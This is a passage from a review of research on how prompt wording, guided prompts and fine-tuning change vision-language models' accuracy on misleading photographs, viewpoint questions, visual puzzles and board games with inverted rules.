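| GPT-5.5 | +16.4 | +20.7 | +10.3 | +15.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +4.8 | +6.2 | +13.1 | +8.0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +2.5 | +2.3 | +10.3 | +5.0 |
| InternVL3.5-2B | +14.2 | −1.0 | 0.0 | +4.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +1.7 | +7.6 | −1.9 | +2.5 |
| Gemma-3-12B | +6.8 | −3.3 | +0.9 | +1.5 |

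All three commercial models improved on every task. Gemini 3.5 Flash gained least on the questions, but it already answered more than 80% of them correctly. The open models gained mostly on true-or-false questions, where guessing can produce many correct answers. InternVL3.5-2B rose from 42.5% to 56.7% on these questions but gained nothing on the other two tasks, so it may have changed which answer it favoured without understanding the scenes any better.

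Telling GPT-5.5 what to reason about seems to have improved its accuracy more than extra reasoning did. Without the guided prompt, its mean accuracy was 48.6% at the default reasoning setting and about 56% at the "medium" and "xhigh" settings. The guided prompt raised it to 64.4%.

Weaker models may gain less because a procedure can only use what the model has perceived. *Seeing is not Enough* (2026) distinguishes perceptual failures, in which the model doesn't extract the decisive detail from the image, from process failures, in which it does but gives a different answer from the one the right procedure would produce. The paper calls a written version of that procedure in the prompt a "process prior". An instruction to inspect the picture carefully might also prevent some perceptual failures.

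Fine-tuning helped the open models far more than the prompt did. Yang and colleagues trained them on 1,630 tasks about locating objects, describing scenes and planning actions, using 600 MSIBench photographs and 400 ordinary ones. They tested the models on the remaining 304 MSIBench photographs. Qwen3.5-9B gained 20.4 points from fine-tuning and 2.5 from the prompt, Gemma-3-12B gained 14.9 and 1.5, and InternVL3.5-2B gained 16.0 and 4.4. Five models gained an average of 15.2 points from fine-tuning.

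The training tasks did not include the benchmark's questions, so the models probably learned something about understanding scenes. But 600 of the training photographs came from the same collection as the test photographs, which gives the trained models some advantage over an untrained one. MSIBench also contains only misleading photographs, so the results don't show whether the guided prompt or the training makes models perform worse on normal ones.

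A guided prompt can also tell the model part of the solution. *VisRes Bench* (2025), a benchmark for visual reasoning, has two versions of each prompt, with the same pictures and answer options. The generic version leaves the model to work out the task, while the guided version names the feature that matters, such as colour or count, and sometimes the type of rule that connects the pictures. The main published scores use the guided version, so they measure performance with that help. The MSIBench prompt reveals less because it describes a way of looking that applies to any photograph.

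### When the model should ignore the image

All of these heuristics try to make a model rely more on the picture, but sometimes a model has to rely on it less. In *Real Images, Worse Judgments*, Jiang, Ning and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate how concrete a word is, or how easily it brings an image to mind. The ratings concern only the word, but they attached a photograph to see whether it would influence the model.

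Attaching a photograph often distorted Qwen2.5-VL's word ratings. People give "nature" an average concreteness rating of 2.92 out of 5. The model rated it 3 when the attached image was blank and 5 when it was a photograph. The distortion was worst for words that are hard to picture. On a seven-point scale, the model's root mean square error against human ratings of these words rose from 1.64 without an image to 2.34 with a photograph from ImageNet, a large image collection. Photographs also raised people's ratings, but without the same broad loss of accuracy.

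Jiang and colleagues then added one sentence to the prompt, warning that the image might be irrelevant and telling the model to rate only the word. This clearly reduced Qwen2.5-VL's errors on the hard-to-picture words. It often helped on abstract words too, but only slightly, and it made little difference on words that are easy to picture.

For concrete words, the model did better without the warning to disregard the picture. A photograph of a hammer is useful evidence that "hammer" is concrete, and attaching ImageNet photographs had reduced Qwen2.5-VL's typical error on such words from 1.14 to 0.82 on a five-point scale. The warning removed some of that benefit. Five different wordings produced the same trade-off, so it doesn't seem to depend on one particular phrasing.

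The warning is therefore most useful when someone knows in advance that the pictures are irrelevant. The developer of a vocabulary app might know this, for example, if an illustration from an earlier exercise stays in the conversation. In a general system prompt, the same warning could make a model ignore pictures it needs.

### Scores before and after

The table lists accuracy with and without each method. Gains are not directly comparable across tasks because difficulty and scoring differ. For scenes with reversed roles, the "before" score is for an immediate answer, so the structured prompt's gain includes the benefit of reasoning first. The scores for everyday photographs are means of the three tasks.

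| Method | Model | Task | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured Qualitative Inference | Not named | Classic illusions | Not reported | 69.1 |
| Better image processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Classic illusions | 56.7 | 73.1 |
| Anti-illusion prompts and voting, added to the processing | Claude Opus 4.6 | Classic illusions | 73.1 | 90.5 |
| Structured prompt | Qwen3-VL-8B | Reversed roles | 38.0 | 75.0 |
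| Structured prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reversed roles | 42.0 | 53.8 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reversed roles | 42.5 | 57.5 |
| Structured prompt | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reversed roles | 37.3 | 41.3 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Reversed roles | 40.0 | 58.1 |
| Guided prompt | GPT-5.5 | Everyday photographs | 48.6 | 64.4 |
| Guided prompt | Claude Opus 4.7 | Everyday photographs | 58.7 | 66.7 |
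| Guided prompt | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Everyday photographs | 76.6 | 81.6 |
| Guided prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | Everyday photographs | 45.4 | 47.9 |
| Fine-tuning | Qwen3.5-9B | Everyday photographs | 44.3 | 64.7 |

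## Do written rules help with spatial questions and puzzles?

Written rules often raise accuracy by a few points, but some popular instructions lower it. In counting, the answer is already visible in the picture, so a rule only has to get the model to report it. Spatial questions and puzzles often require the model to work out something that isn't directly visible, such as how a scene looks from the other side or which picture completes a pattern. A rule can then supply a missing method as well as remove an assumption, but many models can't carry out the method they are given.

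### The camera's viewpoint as a default

A rule for the puma's left and right paws is easy to write: swap left and right if the animal faces the camera, and leave them as they are if it faces away.

Spatial questions that involve sideways views take more work. In *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a scene with a ball, a car and a woman in which three different descriptions of the ball's position are all correct.

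| Viewpoint | Faces | Where the ball is |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Into the scene | Behind the car |
| Woman | The right edge of the picture | To the left of the car |
| Car | The left edge of the picture | To the right of the car |

The ball is always on the far side of the car. Someone who faces the right edge of the picture has the far side of the scene on their left, and someone who faces the left edge has it on their right.

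The camera's viewpoint is a sensible default, because English speakers also prefer it when a question doesn't specify one. But it causes errors when the question asks for another viewpoint. Lee, Zhang and their co-authors asked nine models about scenes like this one, with and without stating a viewpoint. They concluded that the models could not switch flexibly between viewpoints.

### Does stating the viewpoint fix the answer?

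Written rules don't help most models with spatial questions and puzzles. In *SPINBENCH*, Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues (2026) tested 43 models on rotation and changes of viewpoint. In one task, the model sees two photographs of a person who has turned and has to say whether the person turned left or right. One version asks for the answer from the person's own viewpoint, and the other from the viewer's.

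The researchers report Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. The percentages below are approximate accuracies, calculated as (1 + κ) / 2 because there are two answer options.

| | Person's own viewpoint (%) | Viewer's viewpoint (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 | 97 |
| Molmo-7B | 17 | 97 |
| InternVL3-38B | 27 | 66 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34 | 65 |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 56 |
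| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56 | 53 |
| GPT-5 | 78 | 81 |
| People | 81 | 63 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 17%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model could evidently tell which way the person turned, but it answered from the camera's viewpoint even though the question specified the other one. Swapping left and right in its answers would have raised its score to 83%. Instructing the model to answer from the camera's viewpoint first and then swap left and right might therefore work, even though naming the viewpoint did not.

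The same instruction would do little for GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. They scored close to chance on both versions, so they probably couldn't identify the turn at all. Only GPT-5 did well from both viewpoints. Human participants did better from the person's viewpoint than from their own, which suggests that they also have a default, but the opposite one.

### When the model knows the view is different

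A model may recognize that someone else sees a scene differently but be unable to work out what they see. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*, showed 103 models a printed card with a toy monkey behind it and asked what the monkey sees on the card. If the card reads "81" from the camera, the expected answer is "18". The models chose among four options and averaged 8.96% correct, when guessing would give 25%. About 76% of answers repeated the text as it appears from the camera.

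The researchers then tested the component skills separately on 24 of the models. On questions about whether the monkey's view differs from the camera's, the models averaged 90.4%. When they only had to rotate the text, without any monkey, they averaged 26.1%, barely above guessing. On the full task they scored 10.3%. Success on the full task correlated with skill at rotation (0.75) but not with recognising that the views differ (0.01). A reminder that the monkey has a different view would therefore repeat something most of these models can already recognise.

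The answer key is flawed, though, because it turns "d" into "p", which is how the letter looks from across a table when the card lies flat. In these pictures the card stands upright, and the monkey would see "b" through a transparent card. This odd set-up may explain some of the errors, but it doesn't affect the poor scores on plain rotation.

### Stating how the objects are arranged

If the model can't read the arrangement of objects from the picture, the prompt can describe it. Zhang and colleagues tested this with questions about how two objects on a tabletop would look from another side. One version of the prompt described the arrangement as seen from the front, for example that a can of meat is closer and a pudding box is farther away. The table converts κ to accuracy as before.

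| | From behind, picture only (%) | From behind, arrangement stated (%) | From the side, picture only (%) | From the side, arrangement stated (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97 | 100 | 69 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 100 | 58 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1 | 86 | 100 | 49 | 55 |
| GPT-4o | 68 | 100 | 47 | 44 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58 | 100 | 51 | 57 |
| InternVL3.5-1B | 33 | 3 | 50 | 56 |
| People | 98 | 98 | 95 | 95 |

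For the view from behind, the added sentence brought all five commercial models to 100%. They only had to reverse the stated relation, so the closer object became the farther one. The same kind of sentence helped much less with side views, and GPT-4o remained slightly below chance. A side view requires a quarter turn, in which near and far become left and right. Seen from the left, the pudding box appears on the left because it was farther from the camera.

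A true statement in the prompt can make the smallest models less accurate. InternVL3.5-1B's score fell from 33% to 3% on the view from behind, probably because it repeated the relation in the prompt instead of reversing it. Models also copied wrong counts in the experiments that overstated the number of objects, but here the prompt's statement was correct and only the viewpoint had changed.

Several methods from 2026 make the change of viewpoint easier or avoid it. *AlloEgo-VLM* (2026) has the model write down the directions and positions of the objects before it describes the scene from either viewpoint. *Keep it SymPL* (2026) uses extracted spatial information to convert the question into a simple symbolic layout, and *Allocentric Perceiver* (2026) reconstructs the scene in three dimensions and calculates how it looks from the object's position. *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric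 Bias in Multimodal Models* (2026) gives the model LLaVA extra inputs that encode orientation. The original LLaVA already had some information about which way a person or object faced, but it seems to have had trouble using it.

### How many facts should a prompt contain?

One well-chosen fact seems to work better than many. Akasaka and Han (2026), in *When More Is Less*, tested three small open models (Qwen2-VL-7B, LLaVA-Next-7B and BLIP-3-5B) on two sets of spatial questions. VSR covers 66 kinds of spatial relation, and EmbSpatial uses cluttered scenes. The researchers tried three additions to the prompt:

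- **Spatial facts** from separate vision programs, such as which object is closer or which way one faces. These raised accuracy by up to 9.6 points and were the most reliable addition.
- **Commonsense statements** about how the objects usually interact. These helped Qwen and BLIP-3 but cost LLaVA 0.6 points.
- **Reasoning instructions** that told the model to work through the information step by step. These added up to 12.2 points on EmbSpatial, for LLaVA and BLIP-3, but lowered accuracy by up to 2.0 points on VSR.

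These are the best results for each type of addition, so a user who picks one without testing should expect worse. Only the reasoning instructions are heuristics that someone could write without seeing the picture. The spatial facts resemble case hints, except that a program, rather than a person, extracts them from the picture.

The most useful fact depended on the model and the questions. On VSR, Qwen gained most from depth and LLaVA from the direction an object faces. On EmbSpatial, Qwen gained most from vertical position and LLaVA from overlap. Giving angles and distances as raw numbers lowered accuracy by up to 9.2 points, while giving the same information in words, such as "close" or "far", generally helped. Commonsense statements helped only when they closely matched the picture, and loosely related ones lowered accuracy below that with the plain question.

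The gains from the three kinds of addition were not cumulative, and combining the additions lowered accuracy in several cases. When the researchers added only spatial facts, accuracy was highest with one fact and generally declined as they added more, up to nine, dropping markedly at around five. Akasaka and Han call this cognitive overload, meaning that the models struggle to integrate many pieces of information at once.

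That may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it. The researchers added the most useful facts first, so each new fact was less useful than the last, and some of the raw numbers did harm even alone. Adding the same facts in random order would help separate the effect of the number of facts from the effect of their usefulness.

### Does "think step by step" help with spatial questions?

Asking open models to reason in writing before they answer (chain-of-thought prompting) slightly lowers their accuracy on spatial questions, on average. Kancheti, Kanade and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Degrades Visual Spatial Reasoning Capabilities of Multimodal LLMs*, compared a plain prompt with one that added this instruction. The 13 datasets covered flat left-right relations, depth, and questions that require several views. The table shows how mean accuracy changed with the chain-of-thought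 prompt.

| Family | Change (points) |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3B: −2.57; 7B: −3.00; 72B: −2.61 |
| Qwen3-VL | 8B Thinking: −0.64 |
| InternVL | InternVL3-8B: −0.58; InternVL3.5-38B: −4.48 |
| LLaVA | 1.6-7B: −1.15; OneVision-72B: −3.09 |
| GPT | GPT-5: −0.65; GPT-5 nano: −1.23; GPT-5 mini: +0.08; GPT-4.1 mini: +0.39; GPT-4o: +0.50 |

All eight open models lost accuracy. The paper gives the average drop as 3%, but these eight figures average 2.3 points. OpenAI's models had mixed results, with most changes too small to matter. They also wrote much shorter reasoning, which the researchers suggest protected them. GPT-5 mini used about 350 characters, compared with about 3,600 for Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking.

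A test with blank images suggests that longer reasoning can hurt accuracy because it gives models more chances to fill in what a scene usually contains. Kancheti and colleagues replaced every picture with a plain grey one and added the option "Cannot determine from the image", which was always correct. Qwen2.5-VL-7B chose it 76.4% of the time with the plain prompt but only 43.4% of the time with a chain of thought. The share fell by 52.8 points for LLaVA-1.6 and 17.5 for InternVL3-8B. In one example, a model trained for spatial reasoning gave coordinates for a cave below some trees, although the picture showed neither.

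Telling a model to think doesn't tell it how to solve a spatial problem. It can also reinforce a mistake about viewpoint. Akasaka and Han give the example of a teddy bear that is to the right of a cat from the camera's viewpoint but to the left from the cat's. With a chain of thought, the model reasoned that the bear was on the right and therefore could not be on the left. That inference is valid only if both statements use the same viewpoint.

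Reasoning may still help when a task requires several steps. Zhang and colleagues tested it on three small models built for spatial or physical reasoning, and all three improved on average. But on a given task, reasoning can help one model and hurt another, even when both were built for similar work. Cosmos-Reason1-7B rose from about 33% to 65% on the view from behind when it had only the picture, while SpaceThinker-3B fell from about 38% to 23% on the same task.

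### Choosing the prompt to suit the question

If different questions need different methods, a program could choose the prompt. Chunhachatrachai, Faure and colleagues did this in *SPATIOROUTE* (2026) for 3,519 questions about videos of indoor scenes. Their program selects one of four prompts based on the first word of the question. For example, a question that starts with "Is" gets a three-step procedure, and one that starts with "Can" gets a short request to judge whether an action is physically possible. In a second version, a small language model writes a prompt for each question without seeing the video.

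| Model | Fixed prompt (%) | Chain of thought (%) | Prompt chosen by first word (%) | Prompt written by a model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 42.0 | 38.9 | 46.7 | 45.7 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 47.3 | 42.1 | 49.5 | 48.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 44.8 | 38.5 | 47.1 | 46.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 48.3 | 47.7 | 50.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 23.3 | 28.2 | 24.2 | 24.0 |

The chosen prompts raised accuracy by 0.9 to 4.7 points, and the simple lookup did slightly better than the prompts written by a model. Chain of thought lowered accuracy for all four Qwen models but raised it for Llama, whose starting score was very low.

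The comparison has a serious weakness. Many of the questions depend on where the observer stands and which way they face, and the dataset provides a sentence that says so. The researchers left that sentence out of the fixed and chain-of-thought prompts but included it in at least some of the chosen prompts. Part of the gain may therefore come from information about the viewpoint, and the choice of prompt may add little.

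The results by question type don't resolve this. Questions that begin with "Which", most of them about directions, improved by 10.0 points in Qwen2-VL-2B and 9.1 in Qwen2-VL-7B, although they fell by 2.9 in Qwen2.5-VL-3B. But these questions got the same prompt as those beginning with "What" and "How", and that prompt contains no method for working out a direction. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the prompt included the observer's position. None of the four conditions was a fixed prompt with the position added, which would have been the right comparison.

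### Naming what to look for in a puzzle

Visual puzzles allow a cleaner test, because the prompt can name the relevant feature without giving the answer. *VisRes Bench* has three levels of puzzles, and each puzzle has four answer options. At Level 1, the model chooses the image that fills in the hidden parts of a photograph. At Level 2, it chooses the missing picture in a three-by-three grid where one attribute, such as colour, follows a rule in each row. At Level 3, several attributes matter at once. The table shows how many points a model gained when the prompt named what to attend to, compared with a generic prompt.

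| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | +0.78 | +9.87 | −1.61 |
| GPT-5 | +1.34 | +6.49 | +3.75 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | +3.95 | +4.69 | −0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B | +4.15 | +3.85 | +5.18 |
| Kimi-VL | +1.00 | +1.32 | +0.39 |
| GPT-4o | +2.79 | +0.13 | +0.21 |

No model's average rose by as much as 10 points at Level 2, although the paper describes gains of 10 to 40 points as common. Gains of that size occurred only on certain puzzles, mostly those about colour. In one type, two pictures in each row share a colour and the third differs. Gemini's accuracy on it rose from 27.8% to 67.0% when the prompt mentioned colour, and GPT-5's rose from 26.3% to 51.0%.

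Naming the attribute helped far less with puzzles about which way an object faces. On the simplest of these, GPT-5 scored 21.6% with the generic prompt and 22.2% with the guided one. GPT-5 often misidentifies orientation, which explains the difference. When asked in a separate test about a single picture from a grid, it identified the colour 97.6% of the time but the orientation only 49.6%.

GPT-5 can often find the rule when the pictures are described in words. It solved 85.0% of the Level 2 puzzles when given a description of each cell in the grid, such as "3 blue globes", compared with about 50% from the images. The descriptions also leave out distracting details, so vision doesn't explain the whole gap, but weak reasoning isn't the main obstacle at this level.

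Rebus puzzles depend much more on wordplay. They represent a phrase with pictures, letters and layout. For example, the word "WATER" curving downwards stands for "waterfall". In *Puzzled by Puzzles*, Lee, Ge and colleagues (2025) collected 432 of these puzzles and labelled each with the skills it requires, from a list of 11 that includes spatial reasoning and phonetic wordplay. They then listed each puzzle's required skills in the prompt.

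| Model | Accuracy with skills named (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 49.77 | +1.61 |
| GPT-4o | 20.79 | +2.04 |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.93 | −0.35 |

With 432 puzzles, changes of this size could be due to chance. A worked example did no better, raising GPT-4o's accuracy by 0.28 points and Qwen2.5-VL-7B's by 0.42 but lowering o4-mini's by 2.33. Without such help, the best model, o3, solved 54.6% of the puzzles, while expert solvers solved 76.4%.

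Lee and colleagues infer that the models can identify the kind of reasoning a puzzle needs but can't carry it out, which would fit the results on rotation. But many of the cues added little to what the puzzles already showed. Text recognition was among the required skills for 340 of the 432 puzzles and image recognition for 301, which is obvious for puzzles made of words and pictures. A more specific cue, such as "the direction of the writing is part of the phrase", would better test whether the models lack the idea or the ability to use it.

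## Can the wording of a question create or remove an assumption?

Wording can do both. A familiar name makes the usual answer more likely, and replacing the name with a neutral word can make that answer less likely. In a test on board games, replacing "winner" and "loser" with made-up words raised the average accuracy of 14 models under unfamiliar rules from 52.5% to 63.1%.

Most prompting heuristics add text to a question without changing its original wording. If the question mentions a puma, that word calls up the model's prior knowledge of pumas, which works against an instruction to set prior knowledge aside. Deleting "puma" removes that cue from the question, although the animal is still in the picture.

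### Adding the subject's name

The questions in VLMBias don't name the subject, but an ordinary user probably would, for example by asking how many legs the puma has. To measure the effect of a name, Vo and colleagues wrote the subject's name, such as "Adidas" or "Ebbinghaus illusion", in a strip added above each picture. They left the picture itself unchanged and asked the same questions.

| Model | Accuracy without the name (%) | Accuracy with the name (%) | Change (points) |
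|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.25 | 13.69 | −6.56 |
| o3 | 18.50 | 12.09 | −6.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.02 | 12.04 | −3.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 16.59 | 13.78 | −2.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 13.88 | 11.21 | −2.67 |
| Mean | 17.05 | 12.56 | −4.49 |

The mean loss is more than a quarter of the correct answers, so it is larger than it looks. The models could already recognise the subjects, so the name probably added little information. It seems to have given the familiar answer more weight. The three thinking models lost the most, and o3 lost about a third of its correct answers. This is weak evidence that thinking models are more sensitive to names, because there are only five models and they differ in many other ways.

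Accuracy also fell when Vo and colleagues put the subject's name in the text of the question. Instructing the same five models to rely only on the image had raised accuracy by 1.87 points. A user who has named the subject might therefore improve accuracy more by deleting the name than by adding the instruction, although nobody has compared the two directly.

### Calling a picture an illusion

The word "illusion" can have a similar effect, even when the picture contains no illusion. Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, took ten well-known illusions and made a version of each without the trick. He calls these versions illusion-illusions, because only a model would mistake them for illusions. The counterpart of the duck-rabbit drawing is an ordinary duck, and the counterpart of the Müller-Lyer figure has two lines of obviously different lengths.

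He showed them to eight models. The three leading ones, GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro Vision, recognised the classic illusions but also treated most of the harmless versions as illusions. When he began each question with "In the following visual illusion", they treated all or nearly all of the harmless versions as illusions. They also did much worse on his control pictures, which were simpler still. The phrase barely affected the other five models, which had done poorly throughout.

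The test has only one picture of each kind, so it gives a rough idea of the effect at best. The added phrase was also false for the harmless pictures. The models may simply have accepted it as true, as they do when a prompt overstates a count.

Larger tests such as VI-Probe have since confirmed that models mistake altered illusions for the originals, but the effect of the label has been studied less. In the closest later test, Watanabe told Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5 in some prompts that the figure was an illusion, what kind it was, or what it was called. None of this reduced the number of illusory answers about how the figure looked. A warning not to be fooled by appearances did, mostly when the models could think first.

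These newer models could usually tell when one shape in a control picture was 10% larger, longer or lighter than the other. Sonnet was right at least 99% of the time, as was Haiku with thinking, while Haiku without thinking was right 77% of the time. But a famous figure can act as a cue even when the question doesn't mention an illusion. The Ouchi pattern normally seems to shimmer. When shown a version without the feature that causes this, the models still said it moved or shimmered in at least 94% of answers.

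Watanabe also told the models, falsely, that one of two equal lines was slightly longer, then asked which looked longer. On control pictures, where nothing else favoured either line, Sonnet chose the line the statement called longer in 84% of the answers that named one. But on the illusions, where the statement always contradicted the expected effect, 81–87% of such answers named the line that the illusion makes look longer.

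### One board, two rules

The effect of removing a familiar word is harder to test on altered photographs, because the picture still suggests the usual answer. *Beyond Perception Errors* avoids this problem with VLM-Fix, a benchmark in which the pictures are normal and only the rules are unusual. It has 300 finished boards each of tic-tac-toe, Reversi, Connect Four, and Dots and Boxes, with no draws. The model has to name the winner or the loser.

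Each board is paired with a standard rule and an inverse rule. Under the inverse rule, three in a row loses at tic-tac-toe and the player with fewer pieces wins at Reversi. The prompt states the rule but never names the game. Because the boards are the same under both rules, a difference in accuracy can't come from the pictures.

Take this tic-tac-toe board:

| X | O | X |
|---|---|---|
| O | X | O |
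| X | | O |

X has three in a row, from the top right to the bottom left. Under the inverse rule, X therefore loses and O wins. VLM-Fix words the question in three ways:

- **Base:** A player with three in a row loses, and the other player wins. Who is the winner?
- **Neutral alias:** A player with three in a row is POM, and the other player is KAP. Who is KAP?
- **Meaningful alias:** The same as the neutral alias, plus a sentence which says that KAP is a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one.

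The answer is O every time. The extra sentence in the last version doesn't change it, since the rule already determines who is KAP.

The table gives the average accuracy of the 14 models, in percent, when they had to answer at once. Guessing would score 50%.

| Wording | Tic-tac-toe, standard | Tic-tac-toe, inverse | All games, standard | All games, inverse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 65.7 | 55.5 | 67.1 | 52.5 |
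| Neutral alias | 64.8 | 63.9 | 65.4 | 63.1 |
| Meaningful alias | 64.6 | 53.0 | 66.2 | 53.5 |

With the ordinary words, the models did 14.6 points worse under the inverse rule. The neutral alias reduced that gap to 2.3 points, but with the meaningful alias it was 12.7 points.

With the neutral alias, the two rules differ only in which made-up word goes with three in a row, so there is no familiar rule to contradict and the small gap is unsurprising. With the meaningful alias, however, a single redundant sentence lowered scores by nearly ten points under the inverse rule. The effect was clearest in GPT-4.1, which scored 76.0% on tic-tac-toe under the inverse rule with the ordinary words, 85.3% with the neutral alias and 21.3% with the meaningful one. It still scored 87.0% under the standard rule with the meaningful alias, so it could read the boards but had gone back to treating three in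 a row as the good outcome.

### Which models benefited

The averages hide large differences between models. This table shows accuracy under the inverse rule, averaged over the four games.

| Model | Base (%) | Neutral alias (%) | Meaningful alias (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 74.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7 | 68.9 | 72.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65.0 | 75.8 | 76.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 63.2 | 77.3 | 52.7 |
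| Qwen3-VL-32B | 57.6 | 73.5 | 53.5 |
| Molmo2-4B | 34.1 | 56.6 | 43.8 |

GPT-5.2 gained only two points from the neutral alias. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost almost three, but it was the only model that initially did better under the inverse rule. Claude Sonnet 4 gained about 11 points from either alias, so the favourable meaning did not reduce its gain.

With the neutral alias, Molmo2-4B appears to have gained the most, but its score under the standard rule fell from 63.3% to 51.8%, leaving it close to guessing under both rules. The alias stopped it from applying the standard rule but did not get it to apply the new one reliably. Misreading the boards was probably not the main problem, since the model scored 65.3% when asked directly which player had the line or more pieces.

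Averaged over all 14 models, the neutral alias lowered accuracy by 1.7 points under the standard rule and raised it by 10.6 under the inverse rule, so it improves overall accuracy if more than about 14% of the questions use an inverse rule. For Molmo2-4B, the threshold is 34%. This trade-off matters less here than with altered photographs, because whoever writes the prompt knows which rule it contains and can keep the ordinary words for standard rules.

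Reasoning before answering removed most of the problem for the best models. GPT-5.2 and both Claude models then scored at least 95% on every game under either rule, even with the ordinary words. The weaker models still benefited from the neutral alias. With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 85.8% on Reversi under the standard rule but only 20.7% under the inverse rule. It evidently counted the pieces fairly well and then named the player with more of them. The neutral alias raised its score under the inverse rule to 84.4%.

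### The assumption is mostly in the words

Changes to the pictures made little difference in VLM-Fix. Replacing the usual pieces with random letters raised average accuracy under the inverse rule from 52.5% to 54.9%, and a checkerboard background left it almost unchanged. When the models received the board as typed characters instead of a picture, a gap of more than ten points remained between the standard rule (69.2%) and the inverse rule (58.6%).

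The order of the prompt mattered more for the ten open models. Their accuracy was 21.4 points lower under the inverse rule than under the standard rule when the text came first, and 13.2 points lower when the picture came first. Putting the picture first narrowed the gap mainly by lowering accuracy under the standard rule. It raised accuracy under the inverse rule by only about two points, so it would not be much of a remedy.

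### Replacing words in questions about altered pictures

*Beyond Perception Errors* also tests the same idea on four subjects from VLMBias: animals, logos, flags and game boards. For the puma, the reworded prompt asks the model to count the visible legs but report them as "ITEMs", one per leg. A second change turns the picture upside down to make the subject itself less familiar. The table shows averages for the same 14 models.

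| Change | Animals, accuracy (%) | Animals, bias rate (%) | All four, accuracy (%) | All four, bias rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | 93.2 | 11.6 | 76.7 |
| Picture upside down | 5.7 | 88.9 | 13.3 | 70.9 |
| Reworded question | 8.5 | 83.8 | 15.0 | 69.5 |
| Both | 22.2 | 67.5 | 20.7 | 58.9 |

Rewording the question gained 3.4 points overall, more than the instruction to rely only on the image, but the two experiments used different models and subjects. GPT-4.1, which was tested in both, gained 2.1 points from the rewording and 0.5 from the instruction. Neither gain is large enough to rule out chance.

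On the animals, the two changes together gained 18.6 points, far more than the 7.0 points they gained separately. One explanation is that either the picture or the question can make the model recall the usual number, so removing one cue helps little while the other remains. This would also explain why new words worked so much better for the board games, where nothing in the picture shows which rule applies.

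The rewording removes the word "animal", but it doesn't isolate the effect of removing a name, because it keeps "legs" and adds "visible", which could act as a mild instruction to look. The benefits were also uneven. With both changes, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 4.6% to 39.9% on the animals but fell from 33.1% to 20.8% on the logos, while GPT-4.1's fell from 9.9% to 5.9% on the animals. InternVL3.5-4B gave the familiar number of legs for only 22.0% of the animals, down from 98.4%, but its accuracy reached just 15.0% because most of its new answers were wrong in some other way. The published results don't include normal animals with the reworded question, so it is unknown whether the rewording lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures.

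### Training on one rule

In VLM-Fix, training on a single rule mostly swapped one assumption for another instead of removing it for good. Qwen2.5-VL-3B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were each trained on 8,192 questions, using either supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate correct answers, or reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. After training on the standard rule alone, they did better under that rule but worse than the untrained model under the inverse one. Training on the inverse rule alone had the opposite effect. Reinforcement learning lowered performance under the other rule less than fine-tuning did.

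Training on both rules worked better. Models trained under both rules on tic-tac-toe and Reversi also improved under both rules on Connect Four and Dots and Boxes, which were not used in training. Because the same kind of board could have opposite outcomes under the two rules, the models may have had to use the stated rule.

A similar experiment used simple computer drawings of birds with one to three legs and normally four-legged animals with three to five. Both Qwen models had scored 0% on the VLMBias animals. After fine-tuning on the drawings, the smaller one scored 34.6% and the larger one 21.8%, and reinforcement learning brought them to 23.1% and 22.2%. Scores on the other VLMBias subjects rose by less, and less consistently, so training on unusual numbers of legs evidently did not stop the models from assuming the usual number of stripes.

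### Changing the answer from inside

A last experiment in *Beyond Perception Errors* partly repaired the errors without training or new wording. It edits one vector, at the end of the question, in one of the model's last 12 layers:

1. A linear classifier reads the vector and predicts which rule applies and which answer is right.
2. The procedure looks up the average vector from other questions with that rule and that answer.
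3. It moves the model's vector to that average, and the model then produces its answer.

This raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's accuracy most on Reversi and Dots and Boxes, mainly in the later layers, but did little for Connect Four. On VLMBias, average vectors taken from the models trained on the drawings helped Qwen models without that training tell two legs from three.

The repair is a modest result because the classifier chooses the answer and the edit only passes it on. When it works, it shows that the late layers contain information about the right answer, much as the probes for the fifth leg did, but not that the model has become better at applying an unusual rule.

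### Texture or shape?

Wording can also influence which feature a model relies on when two features of a picture conflict. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues, 2025) used 1,200 pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as an elephant's outline filled with the texture of bottles. Among answers that named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 96% of the time, while most of the models, which date from 2023 and early 2024, chose it between 53% and 74% of the time.

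The researchers then asked several models to identify the shape or the texture. Compared with a neutral question, asking for the shape often changed little, while asking for the texture had a clearer effect. The small effect of asking for shape wasn't due to a ceiling, since the models were still far below the human figure for shape.

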